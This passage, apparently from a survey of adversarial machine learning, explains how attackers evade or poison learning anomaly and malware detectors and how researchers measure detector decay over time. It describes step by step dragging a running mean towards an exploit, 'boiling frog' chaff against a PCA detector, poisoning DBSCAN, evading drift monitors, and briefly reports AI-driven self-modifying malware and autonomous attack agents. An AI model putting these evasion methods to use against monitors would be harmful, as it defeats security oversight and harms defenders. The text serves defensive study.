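This bank had labels. Without them, an anomaly detector retrained on all recent payments would do worse, because it would learn to treat the frauds as normal. If frauds of €90 make up 2% of payments, the mean rises to €50.80 and the standard deviation to about €15.87. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean rises from €95 to about €98. How far attackers can raise the threshold over many rounds depends on their share of the training data.

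### Detection as a game

Dalvi and colleagues model this contest as a game between the owner of a supervised spam filter and a spammer. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with each change, and so leaves a message alone if the losses from disguising it would exceed the gain. The spammer also can't change an email too much, because it would no longer sell the product.

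The filter uses naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and adds up the evidence. A word counts towards spam if it is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and against it otherwise. The spammer knows how much each word counts and looks for the easiest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

A filter that expects this can respond. For each incoming message x′, it works out which original spam messages x the spammer would have turned into exactly that message, and adds up their probabilities:

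P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′.

Here A(x) is the spammer's best disguise for x, or x itself if the spammer would send it unchanged. A message with just enough innocent words to pass the old filter now looks suspicious, because a disguised message would look the same.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The results below are for a filter whose owner considers blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as letting a spam message through.

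| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the standard filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

With 20 extra words per message, the spammer got all 481 messages past the standard filter. The researchers also simulated ordinary drift by training both filters on this collection and testing them on a different one, which included conference and job announcements. The results were only marginally worse than those of filters trained on the second collection. Changing the source of mail therefore hurt the standard filter much less than adding words chosen to evade it.

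The filter's recovery from 481 missed messages to 93 depends on generous assumptions. The filter's owner is assumed to know the spammer's costs and strategy, have clean training data and adapt after the spammer does. The spammer is assumed to know the filter exactly and not expect it to adapt. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead study how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier.

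When Dalvi and colleagues let the game between spammer and filter continue, with the spammer adding words, it never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. These words become common in spam, so the next filter stops counting them as evidence that a message is legitimate. The spammer then switches to other words. The original words become rare in spam again, so the filter after that counts them as evidence of legitimate mail, and the spammer goes back to using them. Each return is a response to the latest filter, though from outside it would look like recurrent drift.

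An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists in a simplified game, where every disguise either reduces the attacker's payoff by the same fixed amount or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has. They left the general case open, and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton later studied equilibrium in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*.

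*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) applied similar thinking to supervised malware detectors that defenders retrain repeatedly. Baqazi's course slides on the paper, which have the same title, define adversarial drift to include changes that only make later evasion easier, so the term also covers poisoning.

Kantchelian and colleagues propose training separate classifiers for separate malware families, to limit how far one attacker's campaign can affect the whole system. They also want each new model to classify the most damaging known samples correctly. They add lists of known malicious and known harmless files to the learned model, because an attacker can resend a sample that got through. Machine-learning practitioners usually distrust a model that makes no errors on its training data, since it may generalise badly and some labels may be wrong. An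 anomaly detector can also use lists of known files, but it has no labelled families to separate.

### When attacks look exactly like normal data

Retraining works only if attacks still differ in some way from normal data. Kantchelian and colleagues introduced the term data nullification for attacks that remove this difference. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, this happens when attackers learn enough about the legitimate training data to imitate it perfectly. The defender then has to find new features by examining individual samples, which is tedious.

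The share of attacks any detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between malicious and normal data. If attackers reduce that distance to 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.135% catches at most about 10% of attacks. If they reduce it to zero, the detector catches 0.135% of attacks, the same rate at which it flags normal events. More data or a better model can't raise this limit as long as the features stay the same. In the payment example, the distance is zero when fraudulent payments match honest ones in size, so the bank needs another feature, such as the shop or the time of day.

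Sethi and Kantardzic argue that a detector can make nullification easier if probing it reveals too much. In their example, legitimate data have the value 1 on both of two features and malicious data have 0 on both. If the detector uses both features, the attacker learns by probing that both matter and sends (1, 1), which is identical to the legitimate data. A detector that uses only the first feature is easier to evade, but it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1), so probing never reveals which value of the second feature is normal. If the attacker changes only what is necessary and sends (1, 0), the defender can still use the second feature to separate the attack from legitimate data.

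A tight boundary around normal data makes an anomaly detector harder to evade, but the attacks that do succeed lie so close to normal data that the defender struggles to detect them or recover from them. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) applies this criticism to restrictive one-class models, although a tight boundary usually seems safer in anomaly detection. The paper recommends hiding the importance of some features from attackers. Sethi and Kantardzic use this idea in their Predict-Detect framework, where a second, hidden model signals attacks.

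The argument depends on attackers changing only what they must. An intruder who can watch a real user may copy everything, including features the detector ignores. A looser detector also lets more attacks through at the start, which makes it a poor choice where one successful attack can do serious damage. In many cases, a better protection is that attackers can't fully imitate normal behaviour and still achieve their goal. Ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files at some point, so it can't behave exactly like a word processor.

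### Poisoned samples and fake concepts

An attacker can change the attacks themselves to evade a detector, and can also use poisoning to interfere with how the detector adapts. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, by Korycki and Krawczyk, divides poisoning into attacks that insert separate corrupted samples and attacks whose samples together form a coherent but false concept.

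An attacker may alter the features of individual samples or, if the detector is supervised, give them wrong labels. Suppose an office program has just changed its network behaviour. An attacker who keeps sending events typical of the old version makes the change look smaller than it is and slows the detector's adaptation. Noisy samples can instead make the model overfit the recent data, so it performs badly on later data. An outlier filter may remove such samples if they are rare. Korycki and Krawczyk expect them to impair adaptation to a real change without setting off a false drift alarm.

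A false concept is more dangerous because its samples resemble each other, as they would after a real change. It can make a detector adapt when nothing has changed, or draw it towards the wrong concept during a real change. If the samples imitate the old behaviour consistently enough, they can hide a real change altogether. The attacker needs to know much more about the data to do this. The methods in the previous section that wait for unusual values to persist offer little protection, because this attacker can make those values persist.

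Either attack can also waste labelling effort. If the defender sends the poisoned samples to experts, labelling them takes time and money even if the experts recognise every one as poisoned.

Korycki and Krawczyk build a drift monitor that is meant to resist poisoning. To tell real drift from fake drift, they suggest assuming that real drift becomes more and more common in the stream, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. This assumption is reasonable for a patient attacker with few resources, but it fails for an attack like Mirai, which filled the whole stream while it lasted.

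### What drift monitors can see

A drift monitor can track a detector's errors or its inputs. Tracking errors is more direct, but it requires labels, and *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) points out that feedback on a deployed model's decisions may come slowly or not at all.

Evasion makes the shortage worse, because analysts mostly investigate events that the detector flags. The detector from the first section has a threshold of 3, and one in every thousand events is an attack. If attackers lower their mean score from 4 to 2, true alarms fall from 841 to 159 per million events, while false alarms stay at 1,349. To the analysts, this looks the same as attacks becoming five times rarer. To tell the difference, they would have to label events that raised no alarm, and a random sample of 20,000 events would contain only about 20 attacks.

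Monitors that track inputs need no labels, but they respond to any change, even one that does not harm the detector. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that the resulting false alarms waste labelling effort and make operators trust the monitor less. Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and added an artificial label. In some parts of the table, they changed how the label depended on the other columns. Three of their five tests each raised false alarms in at least 98% of the unchanged parts. For one of the three, they traced the false alarms to columns of identifiers.

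The most reliable test raised false alarms in only 3.2% of the unchanged parts and detected about 80% of the strong changes. But it became unreliable when the changes affected fewer than about 0.6% of labels, and attacks that make up one event in a thousand (0.1%) would fall below that level.

The same researchers also repeated an earlier benchmark on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. It included adversarial changes, which are small alterations calculated to make a classifier fail. Two of their tests compared distributions one dimension at a time, using either single pixels or random combinations of pixels. The third, a kernel test, compared the distributions as a whole. Adversarial changes were the hardest to detect. On the photographs, with samples of 1,000 images, neither one-dimensional test detected any of them, and the kernel test detected them in one of 15 trials (7%).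 All three tests detected about 60% of the shifts that combined image changes with missing classes. Pullu and colleagues explain that adversarial changes target the classifier's decision boundary and leave the distribution of each pixel almost unchanged.

When adversarial changes affected only 10% of the images, the tests typically missed them at every sample size. This failure isn't specific to attackers, because the tests also missed rotations and similar transformations at 10%. When half the images were rotated, shifted or zoomed, two of the tests typically detected the change from 500 images onwards, but when half were altered adversarially, the evidence rose and fell as the sample grew. Only the kernel test typically gave a clear signal of adversarial changes, and only when every image was altered.

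These figures come from images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Malware has to keep working after it changes, so an attacker has less freedom to alter it. However, the alterations in these tests were designed to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the drift monitor could try to evade that too. For example, Sethi and Kantardzic's earlier monitor, MD3, ignores most harmless drift by counting only the samples that fall where the classifier is uncertain. They later pointed out that an attacker can avoid it by sending samples that the classifier accepts with confidence.

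### Attackers in the field

Real attackers respond to detectors. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The resulting drift depends on deployed models, although the developers are responding to many detectors at once rather than to one company's. *Trident* also cites Microsoft's report of blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025. Many of these files may be altered versions of existing malware, because attackers can change a file's appearance without changing what it does. Changing its behaviour while still doing the intended damage is much harder.

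Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google has identified at least five malware families that use AI to change themselves to escape detection. That purpose matches the third of Sethi and Kantardzic's properties. But malware that keeps rewriting itself would vary whether or not a detector had caught it, so the finding doesn't show that the changes depend on any particular detector's model.

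A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems of several AI agents. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found a system that could attack computers with missing software updates without a person directing each step. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers are mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but "with much greater speed and scale". *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026), written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code before it runs. The company sells such detection, but its finding fits Hultquist's account that attackers are mostly using familiar methods.

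When attackers adapt, a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how quickly they do so compared with how often the defender retrains. Suppose a defender retrains every 30 days and attackers need ten days to find a version that gets through. The detector works for a third of the time. If AI cuts the search to one day, it works for one day in 30. Retraining daily would recover some of the lost protection, but a detector that learns from each day's data also gives attackers a chance to influence it every day.

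## How far can an attacker move a detector that keeps learning?

Researchers have calculated how far an attacker can shift a simple anomaly detector that flags events too far from a running mean. The distance depends on how fast the detector forgets old data and what share of the new data the attacker supplies.

The question came up in the design of virus and intrusion detectors. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis, of a detector that never discards data, to work by Blaine Nelson in 2005 and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended it to detectors that discard data and to attackers who control only part of the data.

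### Dragging the mean

The detector treats each event as a point in space. For example, it can turn a web request into a list of numbers that count how often each short sequence of characters occurs. It keeps the mean c of n past events and flags any new event that lies further than a fixed radius r from c. It updates the mean with each event it accepts and discards the events it flags. The operator sets r by hand. A longer journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012), warns that adjusting r automatically would give attackers something else to poison.

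The attacker wants to use a particular exploit that is currently outside the radius. The attacker can send new events but cannot change old ones. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows c and r. They argue that a security tool should not depend on keeping its method secret, and that an attacker can estimate the mean by recording traffic to the same application.

An attacker moves the mean, c, fastest by placing each event on the line from c to the exploit, exactly r from c. An event further away would raise an alarm and leave the mean unchanged, and a closer one would move it less. Each event shifts the mean towards the exploit, so the attacker can place the next one a little closer to the exploit. The attack ends when the exploit is within r of the mean.

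The displacement D is the distance the mean has moved towards the exploit, measured in radii. An exploit that starts 1.18 radii from the mean lies 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker needs D = 0.18.

### Why forgetting helps the attacker

Suppose the detector starts with n normal events and never discards any. When the k-th attack event arrives, it is one of n + k events in memory, so it moves the mean by 1/(n + k) radii. After i attack events the displacement is

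D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

Each event moves the mean less than the one before, because the memory keeps growing. To reach a displacement D, the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) events, which grows exponentially with D.

A fixed window removes this protection. In the simplest version that Kloft and Laskov analyse, the detector removes one average event from its memory whenever it adds a new one, so the memory always has the weight of n events. Each attack event then moves the mean by 1/n radii, so i attack events move it by D = i/n radii.

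Most real windows discard the oldest event. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as equally insecure, but it is a little worse. Early in an attack, the discarded events are normal ones from around the original mean, so losing them also moves the mean towards the exploit. Over the first n attack events, the displacement after i events is about e^(i/n) − 1.

| Memory, with n = 1,000 | Attack events for D = 0.18 | For D = 1 | For D = 3 |
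|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 197 | 1,718 | About 19,100 |
| Fixed, removes an average event | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fixed, removes the oldest event | 166 | 693 | About 1,670 |

For a distant exploit at D = 3, an attacker needs more than six times as many events against a detector with unlimited memory as against one with the simplest fixed window. At D = 0.18, the attacker needs only 17 more events, because ln(1 + i/n) is almost equal to i/n when i is small compared with n, so the exponential growth in the number of events has hardly begun. All 20 real web server exploits that Kloft and Laskov measured lay within 0.18 radii of the boundary.

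A detector could instead remove the stored event most similar to the new one, to keep its memory varied. Attackers would then mostly replace their own earlier events, which should slow them down. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored events and between 2 and 100 features. The displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack events. With few features, the attack was about as slow as it was against a detector with unlimited memory, but with many features it was faster than against one with the simplest fixed window.

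Kloft and Laskov then tried the rule on web traffic with 250 stored requests. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of them, depending on the exploit, or at most about 88. The attacker progressed roughly half as fast as the formula for the simplest window predicts, partly because not every point in the feature space can be turned into a valid web request. Kloft and Laskov got round this by joining pieces of normal requests. They suggest hiding the result in a part of the request that the server ignores, although very long requests might attract attention.

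Retraining more often also reduces the number of attack events needed. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) calculated the minimum for a detector that retrains in rounds and has no earlier data. For D = 3, their formula gives 27 attack events over four rounds and 10 over ten rounds. With no limit on the number of rounds, the minimum is 8. Extra rounds help the attacker because each one moves the boundary outwards, so the next events can be placed further out.

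### The price of a longer memory

An operator can slow the attack by increasing the window length n, but this also slows the detector's response to genuine change. If normal behaviour shifts and a detector with the simplest fixed window accepts the new events, each event closes 1/n of the remaining gap between the detector's mean and the new one. Closing 90% of the original gap therefore takes about 2.3n events. A window ten times longer makes both the attack and the adaptation ten times slower.

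With unlimited memory, closing 90% of the gap takes 9n events, and n keeps growing. If a detector has a million events in memory, an attacker needs about 197,000 events to reach D = 0.18 when the memory is unlimited and 180,000 when it is a fixed window. But the unlimited detector takes nine million events to adapt to a genuine change, compared with 2.3 million for the fixed window. Against nearby exploits, unlimited memory therefore adds very little security and makes the detector much slower to adapt.

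A window chosen only to follow drift may be far too short to resist poisoning. In the earlier example of slow drift, the best window was about 630 observations. If the detector used a running mean over that many events, an attacker could reach D = 0.18 with only 113 events of their own. Methods that set the window from the data, such as FITNESS, are harder to analyse because attack events can also affect the window's length.

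### A ceiling on the displacement

So far, we have assumed that the attacker supplies every new event. A deployed detector also receives normal events, which pull the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the training stream, and suppose for now that the detector accepts every normal event. Kloft and Laskov analyse the simplest fixed window.

An attack event arrives with probability ν and moves the mean forward by 1/n radii. A normal event arrives with probability 1 − ν. Normal events lie around the original mean on average, so each one pulls the current mean back by D/n radii. The expected change in D at each step is therefore

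(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n.

This is positive at first, because the normal events have no displacement to undo. Their pull strengthens as D grows, and it balances the attacker's effect when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. The limit is about 0.053 radii for an attacker with a 5% share and 0.25 radii for one with a 20% share.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share of the training stream that an attacker must control to reach an exploit at D, ν = D/(1 + D). That share is about 15% for D = 0.18 and 75% for D = 3. Barreno and colleagues cite a limit of the same form that Kearns and Li proved for supervised learning. A classifier cannot, in general, keep its error rate below ε if attackers control ε/(1 + ε) or more of its training data.

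The ceiling doesn't depend on the window size n, which affects only how quickly the attack approaches the ceiling. The displacement reaches half the ceiling after about 0.69n/(1 − ν) events in total, so a longer window gives the defender more time to notice the attack but doesn't change the share of events the attacker needs.

The window size also affects how far the mean can move by chance beyond its expected position. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the standard deviation can be as high as about 0.02 radii under Kloft and Laskov's variance bound, which is large compared with a ceiling of 0.053. An attacker who needs to succeed only once might wait for a lucky run of events. With a window of 100,000, the standard deviation is at most about 0.002. Kloft and Laskov simulated that case for 500,000 events, and the displacement closely followed the predicted curve.

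### When the detector starts rejecting normal events

As the mean moves, some normal events on the far side fall outside the radius. The detector flags them and leaves them out of the mean, so they no longer pull it back. An attacker who has moved the mean far enough can therefore move it faster. Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a limit α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version of the detector and switches off learning for a while.

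As long as the rate stays at or below α, they prove that the expected displacement is at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

This equals ν/(1 − ν) with the attacker's share ν replaced by a slightly larger one, 1 − (1 − ν)(1 − α). So at worst, each normal event that the detector rejects helps the attacker as much as another attack event would.

| Attacker's share | Ceiling if the detector accepts all normal events | Ceiling with a false positive limit of 0.5% |
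|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The limit barely changes the ceiling for attackers who control more than a few per cent of the data. But it may stop a large attack well before it reaches the ceiling, since moving the mean by a whole radius would usually cause many false alarms.

But a limit on the false positive rate offers little protection against nearby exploits. Suppose the detector uses one feature, normal values follow a bell curve, and the radius is 3.29 standard deviations, which gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. Moving the mean by 0.18 radii raises the rate to only 0.35%. A limit of 0.5% would take effect at about 0.22 radii, after the detector had accepted the exploit.

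### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on requests to a web server at a German research institute, Fraunhofer FIRST. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days and used a random sample of 2,950. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit that security professionals use to test their own systems. The detector compared requests by the three-character sequences they contained.

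The researchers measured how far each of the 20 exploits lay outside the boundary of a detector trained on 1,000 normal requests, and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need. The closest exploit, against a mail server's administration page, was 0.058 radii outside the boundary and required 5.5% of the traffic. The furthest, against Microsoft's IIS web server, was 0.179 radii outside and required 15.2%. Fifteen exploits required between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five required less than 10%.

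These 20 figures come from the formula. The researchers then simulated poisoning attacks for the furthest and the closest exploit.

| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the boundary | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| Closest to the boundary | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The formula was accurate in both cases. Its predictions ignore normal events that the detector rejects, but including them changes little. With a false positive limit of 0.5%, the share needed for the furthest exploit falls from 15.2% to 14.8%, which is still between the shares used in the failed and successful attacks.

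Kloft and Laskov say that supplying this much traffic could be exorbitantly expensive for an attacker on a highly visible site. It would not have been on the institute's own server, which received about 14,500 requests a day. A 15.2% share there would have taken about 2,600 extra requests a day, or fewer than two a minute. With a 16% share and a window of 1,000 requests, the formula predicts that the detector would have accepted the exploit in less than five hours, after about 3,340 requests, 535 of them from the attacker.

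The attacker's share of the traffic also changes with the time of day. A hundred attack requests an hour make up 1% of the traffic when the server receives 9,900 others, but half when it receives 100 others. A detector that always learns at the same rate per request is therefore easiest to poison when the site is quiet. The defender could limit how many requests from any one source enter the training data, though attackers can spread their requests over many computers.

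### When normal behaviour moves too

The limit on how far an attacker can move the detector holds only if normal events stay centred where they began, because otherwise they don't pull the mean back to the right place. Detectors are designed to keep learning because the centre of normal events often moves. Kloft and Laskov drew the "new" normal requests in their experiments at random from the same pool as the training data, so the experiments confirm the formula for a detector that had no need to adapt.

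If normal behaviour instead shifts by m radii towards the exploit, normal events pull the mean towards the new centre, and the ceiling becomes m + ν/(1 − ν), measured from the original mean. If m is 0.1, an attacker needs only about 7% of the traffic to reach the exploit that previously required 15.2%. A shift in the opposite direction would make the attack harder, but the attacker can wait for a helpful shift without having to cause it.

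Genuine drift can also trigger the safeguard that limits false positives. In the example with one feature, suppose normal values rise permanently by one standard deviation. The false positive rate jumps from 0.1% to 1.1%, more than twice the limit of 0.5%. The operator restores the old version of the detector and switches off learning. But the old version's mean is now wrong, so the rate remains at 1.1%. If learning resumes, the safeguard switches it off again because the rate is still above the limit. The detector can't adapt until someone checks the new events and overrides the safeguard.

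Slow drift can have the same effect. With the simplest fixed window, the mean trails a steady drift by the drift per event times the window length, n. In this example, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations brings the false positive rate to 0.5%. A detector with a window of 1,000 events can tolerate a drift of about 0.7 standard deviations per thousand events, and one with a window of 10,000 can tolerate only a tenth of that. A longer window slows the attacker, but it makes the safeguard more likely to stop the detector from learning when the data drifts harmlessly.

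Kloft and Laskov recognise part of this problem, warning that too low a limit would switch off updates almost permanently and too high a limit would let an attack through. They suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and estimating the false positive rate before the detector learns from it. The delay gives a better estimate, but the operator still can't tell from the rate alone whether an attacker or a software update moved the data.

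### Gradual poisoning of a network-wide detector

An attacker can also change what a detector classes as normal without moving its mean. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied a detector for large computer networks. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. Traffic on a network's links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns describe most of it. The detector flags moments when a large part of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns.

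The attacker plans to flood one route through the network and already controls the point where it begins. During the week before the flood, they add junk traffic, known as chaff, whose volume varies a lot from moment to moment. PCA models normal traffic using the patterns that account for most of its variation, so after the next weekly retraining, those patterns include large swings on this route. The flood then fits the model and raises no alarm.

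Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. It missed twice as many when chaff raised traffic on the attacked route by an average of 4%, and 24% when chaff raised it by 10%. The most effective chaff added more junk when the route was already busy, which requires the attacker to know the traffic level where the route starts. Chaff that switched on and off at random did less damage. Giving PCA more patterns to learn did not protect the detector.

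The researchers also increased the chaff slowly, in a "boiling frog" attack. When the volume grew by 5% a week, half the floods evaded detection after three weeks. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to do the same but were harder to notice. Each time the detector is retrained, it learns the previous week's chaff as normal behaviour, so the attacker never has to make a large change at once.

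*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes a defence of the same name, which is also a PCA-based anomaly detector. It replaces ordinary PCA with PCA-Grid, which uses a measure of variation that a minority of extreme observations can't greatly inflate. It also sets the alarm threshold differently, because the usual formula would have flagged too many normal events when used with PCA-Grid.

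Nelson reports that ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed similarly on clean data. With 10% chaff, the original detector became much worse at separating floods from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. The original was especially weak on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, because its normal patterns covered those routes so well that floods there left little traffic unexplained. ANTIDOTE did not have this weakness.

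The running mean in the one-feature example shows why this kind of defence works. An attacker with a 15.2% share of the data can move the mean by about 0.59 standard deviations. If the detector used the median instead, the same attacker could move it by only about 0.23, however far away they placed their events. They would need about 31% of the data to move it by 0.59. But the median is slow to follow genuine change. After a sudden large jump in normal behaviour, the median of a window stays among the old values until new events fill half the window.

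### How many samples other detectors need

The ceiling ν/(1 − ν) applies to detectors that compare events with a mean. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would need against three other methods: the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data; DBSCAN, which groups points that have enough close neighbours and treats isolated points as anomalies; and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. Bhargava checked the estimates against the number of samples that real anomalies in standard test data sets required, because an operator could use such figures to judge whether a detector is worth deploying.

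The answer can be very different for DBSCAN. Suppose it accepts any point within 1 unit of a core point, which is a point with at least five points, including itself, within 1 unit. The exploit lies 3 units beyond the last core point. An attacker can send five events to a spot 1 unit out towards the exploit, then five more to a spot 2 units out. The detector accepts each event on arrival, and it then accepts the exploit because the second group's points have become core points and are 1 unit away.

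These ten events would be enough whether the detector had stored a thousand normal events or a million. Normal events elsewhere don't pull the groups back, so the limit for a running mean doesn't apply. If the detector has a fixed window, the attacker has to replace the events as they expire, which takes more work on a busy site. Requiring more neighbours would also add to the attacker's work, but the detector would then flag more of the rare, legitimate behaviour.

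Bhargava also developed a defence that monitors for the drift that poisoned samples cause. It can reveal an ongoing attack, but using it makes the anomaly detector perform worse. An attacker who knows about such a monitor may try to poison it too.

Some detectors have resisted poisoning in tests. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines an autoencoder that keeps learning from the sensors of an industrial plant. It reports that the detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in SWaT, a data set from a water treatment testbed. The paper suggests that neural networks that monitor physical systems are harder to poison than those that detect malware or classify images. This is plausible because the readings of pumps and tanks have to remain consistent with each other, while a web server accepts almost any input. But the test shows only that particular methods of generating poison failed.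 It sets no limit on what a better method could achieve, whereas a running mean does have such a limit.

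## How quickly do detectors lose accuracy over time?

A detector can lose accuracy even if nobody tampers with its training data. To measure the loss, researchers train a detector on old data, leave it unchanged and test it on data from later years. Their results depend heavily on how they split the data between training and testing and on how common attacks are in the test data.

### How random splits leak future data

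Many published tests use ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the data at random into ten parts, trains a detector on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. If all the data come from one distribution, this gives a good estimate of future performance. If the data span several years, the detector trains on some events that happened after the ones it is tested on.

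Suppose a malware family of 100 nearly identical apps first appears in June 2016. A random 90/10 split puts about 90 of them in the training set, and the detector easily recognises the other ten. A detector trained in May 2016 would have had none of them in its training data. Random splits also leak later normal data into training. If an office program changes its network behaviour in June, a random split puts some events from after the change into the training set, so the test produces few of the false alarms that a detector trained before the change would have raised.

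Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on supervised detectors of Android malware. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016 and set three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can score well just by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the system functions they call.
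- The share of malware in the test must match its share in the real world. For Android they chose 10%, based on estimates between 6% and 19%.

The table compares the F1 scores of two well-known detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app calls system functions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

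| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

High scores are easy to get on the test in the last row, where the loss seems to vanish. That row keeps the dates in order but uses 90% malware for both training and testing. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on this test, because 90% of its alarms would be real and it would miss no malware. With 10% malware, the same detector would score only 0.18.

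### Area under time

One score for a two-year test does not show when the detector failed. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculate a score for each month and summarise the months by the area under time (AUT):

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1).

Here f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive periods. Suppose a detector's F1 over five months is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.45, and their mean, the area under time, is about 0.64. A detector that scored 0.64 every month would have about the same area under time, but an operator who plans to retrain after two months should prefer the first detector.

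Over the 24 test months, the area under time for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. Drebin was ahead of the neural network for the first few months. Anyone choosing only by the best scores in the original papers would have picked MaMaDroid, which scored an F1 of up to 0.99 on a test set that was 86% malware.

Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged only 965 harmless ones, even though harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by about nine to one.

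In an extended study, also titled *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 with a random split to 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. The neural network's F1 fell further, from 0.84 to 0.36, although it had aged better than Drebin in the first study. They also found less drift in malicious Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps.

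A detector can show different rates of decline even when researchers follow the three rules. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, tested malware detectors on two Android data sets that cover the same period and follow established guidelines, and got strikingly different results. They identify five further sources of bias in how researchers choose apps and dates.

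### Network traffic from 2006 to 2015

In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on anomaly detectors. They used Kyoto-2006+, a record of traffic at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. Most of it went to honeypots, decoy computers that invite attacks. They trained 11 detectors on normal traffic from 2006–2010 and tested them on other traffic from those years, then on traffic from 2011–2013 and 2014–2015.

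The performance measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal event. Random guessing gives 50%. Unlike F1, ROC-AUC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common attacks are.

| Anomaly detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD (a one-class neural network) | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
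| Local outlier factor | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| Small language model | 84.5% | 86.1% | 28.2% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 76.9% | 71.4% | 49.6% |

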